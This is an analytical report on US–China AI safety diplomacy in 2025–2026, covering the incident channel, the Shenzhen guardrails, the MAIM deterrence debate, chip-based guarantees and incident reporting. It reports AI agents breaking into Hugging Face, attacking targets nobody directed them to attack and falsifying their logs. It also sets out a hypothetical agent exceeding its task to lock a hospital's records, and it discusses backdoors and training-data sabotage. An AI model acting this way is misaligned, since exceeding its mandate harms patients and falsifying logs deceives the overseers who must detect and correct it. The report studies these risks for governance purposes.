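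On 2 September Bessent called for guardrails and closer communication between the two countries (IANS, *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*, 2026). On 20 September (Caixin, *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话*, 2026), Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during the eighth round of trade talks. The next day Bessent told an American broadcaster that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

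Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported.

The negotiators had agreed to have a channel before agreeing what it was for. People on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that specifics would have to wait until November, according to a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television, which Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces. It listed what remained to be settled:

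- which risks count as major, and when a model's behaviour counts as a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to give other countries a voice

Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against overestimating how much the two countries' interests would coincide. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

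### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No text of the guardrails has been made public.

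Bessent made the more specific claim on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then said it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ for weapons such as the guns on both navies' warships that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a human would be too slow. The first rule would forbid such automatic fire, but the second would probably allow it.

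China's foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also raises the question of whether one commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a person must confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

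If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding goes well beyond the Lima commitment, since it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But the Lima commitment is firmer for now, because both governments put it in writing, while the military part of the Shenzhen understanding is known only from one American official's interview.

### Two accounts and two names

Beijing and Washington describe the dialogue they agreed to in September in similar terms but use different names for it. China calls it the China–US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In late September the Chinese foreign ministry linked the dialogue to UN-centred global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global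 governance*.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Place in wider diplomacy | Managing risk between two competitors | Part of a stable relationship, and a path towards UN-led governance |
| Incident channel | A direct line for serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Military AI after Shenzhen | Humans involved in decisions, at least major ones | AI under human control, with no military limits named |

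Bessent uses "SI" for AI in general, so Washington plainly doesn't mean "superintelligence" in researchers' usual sense of a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the channel would have nothing to report, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not qualify. The name is therefore mostly a matter of presentation, but it could become a practical problem if the two sides ever had to write down what the channel covers, because a text in two languages would need one definition.

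The governments also seem to count the meetings differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the New York talks included the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism. According to Yeni Şafak, the US administration's view is that the November meeting would be the first. The Chinese wording is accurate only because it specifies the trade mechanism, since the Geneva meeting of 2024 took place outside it. Counting from 2026 lets both governments avoid explaining why the earlier talks lapsed.

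### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that the November round had taken place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had set the round for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. The Chinese commerce ministry's update of 19 November, in Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, covered a first video meeting of the new trade council and plans for a farm trade group but announced no date for the AI talks. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month.

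The officials may have met quietly, counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange, or postponed their meeting until after Trump and Xi see each other in Miami in mid-December. Governments do not always announce technical talks, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show which of these happened.

There is even less evidence about the channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement covered who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Neither government has since announced that the channel is open or that anyone has used it.

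The Cold War hotline, a rough comparison, opened ten weeks after the US and Soviet governments signed the agreement for it. By early December 2026, ten weeks had also passed since the announcement of the AI channel. The hotline was a simpler task, though, because its negotiators knew it was for heads of government in a nuclear crisis and had already specified the machines. For the AI channel, making the connection is easier than deciding which of the many strange things AI systems do would justify a call to a rival.

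### Why the talks returned in 2026

The presidents agreed to a dialogue in May, two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have caused the talks to resume, but it probably influenced their content. In May Bessent spoke of keeping models away from criminals. The incident channel became public only in September, after agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. However, few details of the May agreement were available, and officials may already have had such a channel in mind.

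An earlier alarm, over Mythos, does fit the date of the Beijing summit. The Americans had already tried to discuss extreme risks in Geneva in 2024, without result, but by 2026 they could point to an existing model that its own developer considered too dangerous to release. Chinese concern may also have grown. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China has begun to invest more in AI safety since the first talks, citing work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

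The trade truce best explains the form of the talks. Bessent and He, who negotiate tariffs, also lead the AI talks, and the first exchange took place during a trade round. The truce may also explain why the talks did not resume earlier, since it is hard to imagine the two men discussing AI risk in April 2025. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, describes the May summit as another step in six months of de-escalation after the confrontations of spring 2025.

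But AI talks don't always require trade peace. On 14 May 2024, the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. In November 2026 the new data-centre rule angered Beijing, but Xi still discussed AI with Trump three days later. If it emerges that China put off the November round because of that rule, the case that trade disputes and AI talks are linked will be much stronger.

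Each successful step in the AI talks was tied to a meeting between presidents, whatever they thought of each other. Biden, who was much cooler towards Xi than Trump was, got both the Geneva meeting and the Lima statement. Trump and Xi give their friendship much of the credit for their own agreement to an AI dialogue, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and a rare welcome for Trump at the airport. But Trump had been president for sixteen months before they reached that agreement, and his warm words about Xi had not prevented a trade war. Summits give officials a deadline and each leader a reason to want something to announce, and four were planned for a single year.

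Near-parity in capability has the weakest support. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argues almost the opposite, that Trump feels free to allow talks because he is confident the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models trail is an average over several years, so it cannot show why talks began in 2024, stopped, and resumed in 2026. Parity mattered for limits on missiles in the Cold War, but Chan thinks a comparable AI treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so the situation in which parity helped has hardly arisen yet for AI.

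The most likely explanation is that the trade truce made the talks possible, the summits determined when they were announced, and alarm about AI led the two governments to discuss it. The truce's role can be tested soon, because the truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the two governments let it lapse and their officials continue to discuss AI incidents, then shared alarm matters more to the talks than it now appears.

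### The dates

The AI talks lapsed without an announcement, so the table dates their break from the Geneva meeting. Leaders discussed AI again at Lima, and dating the break from then would make it six months shorter. The table lists the AI talks as still unrepaired because there is no record of an open channel or a joint test. If the New York discussion of 20 September 2026 counted as repair, the break would have lasted 28 months. The military talks count as repaired from the date of the presidents' agreement because officers began carrying it out within weeks.

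| Case | Rupture | First official contact | First working agreement | Repair time | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military talks | 5 August 2022 | November 2022 (defence ministers) | 15 November 2023 | 15 months | Chip controls still in force |
| AI talks | 14 May 2024 (last meeting) | November 2024 (Lima), then May 2026 (Beijing) | None confirmed by early December 2026 | More than 30 months so far | Chip controls still in force |
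| Arms control talks | 17 July 2024 | 16 November 2024 (Lima) | None known | More than 28 months so far | Chip controls still in force |
| Science agreement | 27 August 2024 | Contact never stopped | 13 December 2024 | 3½ months | Critical and emerging technologies remain excluded |

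## 2025–2026: the debate on whether deterrence would help rivals cooperate on AI

Rival states might hold back from a race to dominate AI, even without talks, if each could wreck the other's attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* that March, ten months after the only US–China meeting on AI in Geneva. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. They also think the standoff could eventually lead to inspections and joint development.

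### What MAIM would deter, and how

The threats are aimed at any bid for a "strategic monopoly", a lead in AI so large that one state could dominate all the others, including those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a lead to come from fully automated AI research. An AI that did research at 100 times human speed could be copied 10,000 times and run around the clock. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

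A rival would have reason to interfere whether the project succeeded or failed, because it could lose its independence if the project succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if the developers lost control of their AI. A promise to use superintelligence kindly would not remove the motive for sabotage, because it would not prevent accidents.

The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

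1. Espionage, for example by reading the messages of a company's staff.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

These threats can deter only if each government knows roughly what its rival is building and believes the rival would attack a dangerous project. Each government must also be able to tell such a project from a data centre that only runs chatbots for customers, or it might attack the wrong target.

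### Why its authors expect stability, and then agreements

The argument for stability is that large AI projects are very hard to protect. No data centre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that driving them out would weaken the United States. If neither side can protect a bid for dominance, neither has much to gain by starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this stability requires no treaty, only that both governments recognise the position they are in.

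Agreements would come later, because each side would want to avoid an attack. A government could open a data centre to inspection to show that it was harmless, and threaten sabotage if its rival refused to do the same. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether a facility complied, so that no human inspector could take secrets home. Governments could also agree not to bury their data centres and to install switches for shutting projects down jointly. As AI made countries richer and relations relaxed, they might then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

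Hendrycks and colleagues explain in detail why a state would fear sabotage, but they give only a few sentences to détente, the last part of this route. A government that fears sabotage might open its data centres, but it might also hide or fortify them.

### Objections and replies

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that governments would know enough about each other's AI projects for deterrence to work. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They point out that a state must be able to find and stop a dangerous project before it is finished. If a secret project needs six months, a rival that takes four months to find it and three more to organise an attack will be a month too late.

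The largest training runs use many thousands of chips, which makes them hard to hide. But a little extra training might make an existing model dangerous, and would give much less warning. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could let each other monitor more, or could make secret projects take longer by dismantling data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. These measures would probably help, but they would require ambitious agreements. If MAIM becomes stable only after rivals have agreed to monitoring and to dismantling data centres, it cannot explain why they agreed.

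Rivals must also know what would provoke an attack. One possible threshold is a model's skill at hacking, but developers can measure that reliably only after training, when it may be too late for sabotage. A limit on computing power is easier to monitor, but better algorithms keep reducing how much a given skill requires. Hendrycks and colleagues name three capabilities to watch: advanced cyberattack, expert virology and fully automated AI research. They urge governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, but do not specify the point at which an attack would follow.

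Sabotage might not work when needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that even states at war have seldom done severe, well-targeted damage by hacking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans in every kind of thinking.) Advanced AI could also find and repair flaws in its developer's systems. Barnett and Scher add that each side may run out of ways to attack, since every attack reveals a weakness that the victim can then fix.

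Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to expand their stock of cyberattacks for this purpose. But terrorists may be able to exploit the same security flaws as a rival's spies. Barnett and Scher observe that security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals out but weak enough to let rival governments in. Hendrycks and colleagues accept something close to this, since they recommend protecting models against well-funded terrorist groups but not against the most capable states. That balance looks hard to keep for long, because AI companies have their own reasons to shut out foreign spies.

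If hacking stopped working, the threat would depend on missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a government might risk nuclear war by firing on a data centre, mistakenly believing it held a rival's most advanced project. They also point out that MAIM deters only leaders who already understand the threat and believe in it.

Even identifying an attack could be difficult. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so sabotage can be hard to recognize. Covert sabotage deters nobody if developers mistake it for a software bug, and developers who mistake a bug for sabotage may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

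Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, just as analysts of mutual assured destruction were not advocating nuclear war. This is a fair defence of their intentions, but it does not make a mistaken attack less likely. Their practical suggestions answer the objection better. Both sides could agree on what each step on the escalation ladder means, and could build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say which danger is greater.

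### What sabotage and openness do to trust

The assurance game shows how these objections affect the case for cooperation. Here, cooperating means holding back and admitting inspectors, and defecting means racing in secret. The original payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, a state cooperates only if it thinks the probability p that its rival will cooperate is above 2/3.

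If the threat of sabotage cuts the payoff from defecting on a cooperator from 3 to 2, defecting yields 2 whatever the rival does. Cooperating still yields 4p on average, where p is the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperation is therefore better when p is above 1/2, down from 2/3 without the threat.

But inspectors learn where facilities are and how they work, which a saboteur also needs to know. If openness exposes facilities to attack, the payoff from being exploited might fall from 0 to −1. The expected payoff from cooperating is then 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, and the threshold rises to 3/5. If sabotage also stops a cheater only half the time, the average payoff from defecting on a cooperator is 2.5, and the benefit of the threat disappears.

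| Situation | Cooperating yields | Defecting yields | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of sabotage | 4p | 2 + p | 2/3 |
| Sabotage reliably cuts the cheater's gain | 4p | 2 | 1/2 |
| Openness also exposes facilities | 5p − 1 | 2 | 3/5 |
| Openness exposes facilities and sabotage works half the time | 5p − 1 | 2 + p/2 | 2/3 |

These payoffs may understate the case for MAIM, because a state that sabotages a cheater may also limit its own losses. If that raised the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 1, and openness did no harm, a trust level of just 1/3 would be enough for cooperation. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same inspections can make cooperation safer or more dangerous, depending on whether they help an attacker.

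### Slowing AI, and the comparison with cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could slow AI progress but could not halt it permanently. Sabotage works best against huge clusters of chips in known places, but researchers elsewhere would keep improving algorithms and hardware and learning to spread one training run across many sites. Eventually, developers could pass the current frontier without a large data centre that a rival could attack.

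A delay could still be valuable if people used it to develop better safety methods. The effect of deterrence on the AI systems themselves is less clear. Governments would want AI that could outwit and police their rivals, and training for that purpose might encourage AI to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this danger but admit that governments would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

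They think cooperation could also stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, with less risk of war. Governments could agree on safety rules, check compliance and punish violations, perhaps with economic sanctions. Governments could also develop safety techniques together, which sabotage cannot do. The two approaches might help each other, since cooperation would make better use of the time that deterrence provides. But the hostility that comes with deterrence could destroy most cooperation. They conclude that governments should pursue cooperation, but they take no position on whether governments should also pursue deterrence.

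Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own payoff table is a stag hunt in which mutual restraint pays 5, racing alone pays 3, a mutual race pays 1 and restraint against a racer pays 0. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff if a state thinks the chance that its rival will also show restraint is above 1/3. An earlier version of the table puts mutual restraint at 3, and then restraint is never the better choice, even for a state that is almost certain of its rival's restraint. The optimistic result therefore comes from raising one number to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, but this change alters the order, because mutual restraint now pays more than racing alone instead of the same.

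The comparison also treats the two options differently, examining in detail how deterrence might break down but leaving the likelihood of enough international cooperation outside its scope. A verified agreement would probably be better than a threat of sabotage, but if governments can't reach one, the alternatives to deterrence are worse.

### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, look for a way to reassure rivals without threatening them. Each AI chip would carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor would monitor the chip's work and could confirm that the chip had followed certain rules without revealing the developer's code. A stricter version would also block forbidden work. A government could then show, for example, that nobody had used its chips for a training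 run above an agreed size.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that such chips might support. The first is to preserve the balance of power by capping training runs or sharing the best models. The second is to respect other states' sovereignty, above all by not developing anything that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. A leading state would prefer the sovereignty promise because it could keep most of its lead. A trailing state has reason to demand the balance-of-power promise early, since it will have less to bargain with if it waits. Aarne and Petrie call both ideas relatively radical and speculative.

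Another possibility is a mutual veto, in which chips would need a licence to operate and either bloc could switch off much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive version of MAIM. It would still be a threat, but carrying it out would destroy nothing, and the weaker side could use it to bargain for a slower pace or for access to technology.

Rules built into chips might also outlast a change of government. If the chips accept new rules only when most or all of the participating states have signed them, a new president cannot cancel the old ones by order. A state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time and give the others a chance to respond, a protection that ordinary promises between rivals rarely offer.

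But both sides would have to trust the hardware. Observers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and the Chinese government would worry that an American security chip had been weakened too. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the chip jointly, or using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

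Factories would need inspection too. If testers thoroughly examine one finished device in every 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10 per cent chance if the batch is only 100. The tests would be a better safeguard against secret training than against theft, because a secret training run would need many compromised chips, while stealing a powerful model might need only one.

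In the assurance game, such chips would mainly reduce the harm from openness, because a state could prove its restraint without revealing how its AI works. Some harm would remain, because Aarne and Petrie's scheme requires an international register of AI chips and data centres, which would also be useful as a list of targets.

### How long restraint will remain possible

The debate about deterrence assumes that governments will have time to move from threats to agreements. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers a system in which states ban training above a set amount of computing power and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Such a system is feasible while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and most of those chips are in large facilities.

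Better algorithms may undermine monitoring. By various estimates, they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After two years, the same training would take about 11,000 chips at the slower rate (100,000/3²) and about 28 at the faster one (100,000/60²). Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips in one place, but they could easily miss 28. The range is so wide that nobody can give a useful date for when monitoring would stop working.

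A dangerous model would also be much easier to copy than to build. Training might take tens of thousands of chips, but a small cluster could run the finished model. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. A government that deleted its copy therefore could not prove to a rival that no others existed. Barnett rates the development of such a model, and continued progress in algorithms, as almost impossible to reverse.

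He rates a lack of deterrence as reversible, but thinks it could cause restrictions on research to fail and would make a state's refusal of inspections more damaging. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They support using deterrence to enforce an agreement, which is different from using it to get rivals to negotiate one.

Resuming cooperation slowly is riskier in AI than it was in most earlier cases because the time in which monitoring is feasible may be limited. American and Soviet scientists could lose seven years of cooperation on nuclear testing and still measure explosions when they resumed. If AI talks lapse for that long, small groups may be able to train models that governments once hoped to monitor. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might delay the largest projects during a break, but it would not stop the research that makes monitoring harder.

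### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a project is complete, based on a judgement about a rival's research. MAIM also requires data centres to be vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear stability requires forces that can survive one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, stress that nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. MAIM is more comparable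 to the 1972 limits on missile defences, which deliberately left both sides vulnerable, as a ban on buried data centres would.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is very little evidence that deterrence speeds the repair of cooperation on AI. One reason is that successful deterrence is hard to see. Fujimoto and Benz quote the nuclear historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who write that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". If a state makes no open bid for AI dominance, its leaders may fear sabotage, or they may never have planned a bid. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. If they were right, governments were not holding back, so the lack of a bid was not evidence that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) had deterred them.

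The return of US–China talks in 2026 gives the theory little support either. Neither government is publicly known to have set a line beyond which it would sabotage the other's AI, and the trade truce and the summits explain the timing better. The 2025 bargaining over rare earths showed that threats can win concessions, but the concessions covered only recent trade measures, not AI safety.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports one assumption behind MAIM, because it showed that AI agents could get into the systems of an important AI company. It also supports the objections to MAIM, because a state could mistake a similar break-in for sabotage. If the break-in made the two governments more willing to discuss an incident channel, it was because they feared an accident rather than punishment for racing.

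Nuclear relations are a less direct test, and the result is discouraging. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 although each country could still destroy the other. China and the United States also have nuclear deterrents, but the arms control talks that Beijing suspended in 2024 are not known to have resumed. Mutual vulnerability may have helped prevent war in both cases, but it was not enough to sustain cooperation or restore it quickly.

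Most of the debate about MAIM therefore relies on analogies and assumed payoffs. Barnett and Scher described thinking about the threat of sabotage as "nascent" in May 2025, and no later event has directly tested that thinking. The evidence would be better if a government delayed an AI project because of a rival's threat, or admitted inspectors to prevent an attack.

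## 2025–2026: proposals for AI safety cooperation that can survive a dispute

Most proposals for renewed US–China cooperation on AI safety begin with small steps, such as warning the other government about a runaway AI agent. A government can give that warning without slowing its own research or opening a data centre to inspectors.

The most ambitious proposal is a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead other countries in the halt. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside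 a monitored site. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. A halt would prevent far more harm than a warning line, but each side would have to let the other check its chips, so a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan would put much more cooperation at risk.

### The technical work that carries least risk

Safety research can have benefits beyond safety that a government would not want to share with a rival. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but can also make it more capable.

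Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of joint research. It might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might also reveal secrets from outside AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital networks, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of work against these risks and judge two less challenging than the others.

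| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's security, or a hidden flaw lets a cheater fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state bends the standard to favour its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build something harmful | More challenging |
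| Evaluation | A joint test of a model's hacking skill | The test methods show a rival how to get more out of its own models | More challenging |

Verification is a promising area for cooperation because it checks a claim that someone has already made. If a developer says which data a model was trained on, confirming the claim reveals much less than working out the data from scratch. Governments can also limit the check to agreed facts, much as the Open Skies Treaty limits how much detail a sensor may capture. If rivals build the checking tools together, each has more reason to trust the results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws in the tools by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

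Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models to write them. The risk they do carry is political, since states and companies have long used international standards to gain commercial advantages and could use a safety standard in the same way.

Evaluation is harder to share because testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it is, and their techniques may also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling language models to think step by step made them much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Anyone building a dangerous model could also use a test of weapons knowledge as a target. Yet Bessent wants the two governments to exchange testing methods. They could start with tests for false or biased answers,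 which reveal little about national security.

Bucknall and colleagues judged only the risks of the four areas, not their benefits, and they do not say that rivals should avoid the harder ones. Among verification methods, mathematical proofs that software meets its specification don't yet work for large language models, and devices to check how chips are used are at an early stage. Two governments could write a common definition of an incident within months, so protocols look like the better place to start, even though verification would eventually matter more for any limit on AI.

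### What governments still lack

American and Chinese scientists already agree on a good deal about AI safety. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. When scientists met again in Singapore in May 2026, they gave more weight to helping societies withstand AI failures, because prevention efforts had shown gaps. Their priorities included shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

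Governments have done less. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, examined public records from 24 countries up to the end of August. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for joining international bodies and aligning standards. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had such arrangements for warning other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses at home. Public records may miss confidential arrangements, but they suggest that governments join international bodies more readily than they prepare for an emergency.

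The World Internet Conference proposes common fields for incident reports, specialist contact points in each country, criteria for escalation, deadlines for replies, and joint exercises. It cites a World Health Organization exercise of April 2026, in which several countries practised their response to a major disease outbreak. It also recommends that countries compare evaluation methods and test jointly before trying to recognise each other's results. Its study does not cover military AI.

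### A hospital incident, step by step

Suppose an American company tells an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own software. The agent strays onto the network of a hospital group in Chengdu and locks its patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go elsewhere. Chinese officials don't know that nobody ordered an attack.

The hospital's engineers notice the problem first, because the records have stopped opening. They trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia, but they can't tell whether anyone intended the harm. The company can see its agent making unusual connections but may not know that they lead to hospitals. If the agent falsifies its logs, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, the company may see nothing for hours. An incident channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, so that Beijing can ask whether an agent is American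 before anyone in Washington has heard of the incident.

It may also be unclear which country should answer. The American company might have built its agent on a Chinese model that anyone can download, and might run it on a server in Singapore. The World Internet Conference recommends assigning responsibility to whoever has actual control. That points to the company operating the agent, and therefore to the United States, because the Chinese developer cannot switch off a model that someone else has downloaded.

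**Reporting at home.** Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. Some rules exist, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them across several jurisdictions. Suppose the company discovers the problem six hours after the records lock and each deadline runs from the discovery.

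| Rule | Deadline | Latest report after the records lock |
|---|---|---|
| California law, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 30 hours |
| EU code of practice, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 54 hours |
| New York law, for safety incidents | 72 hours | 78 hours |

Even under the fastest reporting rule, Chinese officials could wait more than a day to learn what happened. The American laws also require companies to report to state governments, which do not run the channel, and there is no comprehensive federal AI law requiring reports to Washington. China already requires companies to report incidents, and national guidelines from September 2025 sort AI emergencies into ten categories and four levels of severity. Washington may therefore learn of an accident at an American company more slowly than Beijing would learn of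 one at a Chinese company.

A short first notice, due within an hour or two and open to correction, would be more useful here than a complete report. The EU code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A US–China agreement could include the same rule, because a company that expects its first message to be used as evidence against it will wait for its lawyers before sending it.

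Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a notice would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, a notice would be sent when the agent entered the network under Triolo's trigger, but not until the records locked under Chan's.

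The earlier trigger gives the hospital time to protect itself, but it could produce so many notices that nobody reads them. It would also cover spying with AI agents, which neither government would report. As a workable compromise, technical staff could exchange informal alerts about accidental intrusions and send a formal notice once an intrusion threatens lives or essential services. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should quickly reach the two leaders. A failure at one hospital group probably would not qualify, but the same failure spreading across a province might.

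Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In the first hours, nobody in Chengdu could tell which had happened, so a rule that applied only to accidents would fail when officials needed it most. Officials should be able to state in the first notice that the cause is unknown.

**What the notice says.** The World Internet Conference suggests standard fields for a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of the harm. The American notice in this case would need several more:

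- who operates the agent, and whether anyone has stopped it
- whether a government agency directed it
- how the hospital can recognise and block its traffic
- which engineer the hospital's staff can call

The American company would withhold its model's weights and details of its customers' business, and China would withhold patient records and any map of the hospital's network. The most difficult item is the software flaw that let the agent in. Every hospital using that software needs to know about the flaw, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret for its own use. The two governments could agree to report such flaws to the software's maker instead of to each other. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

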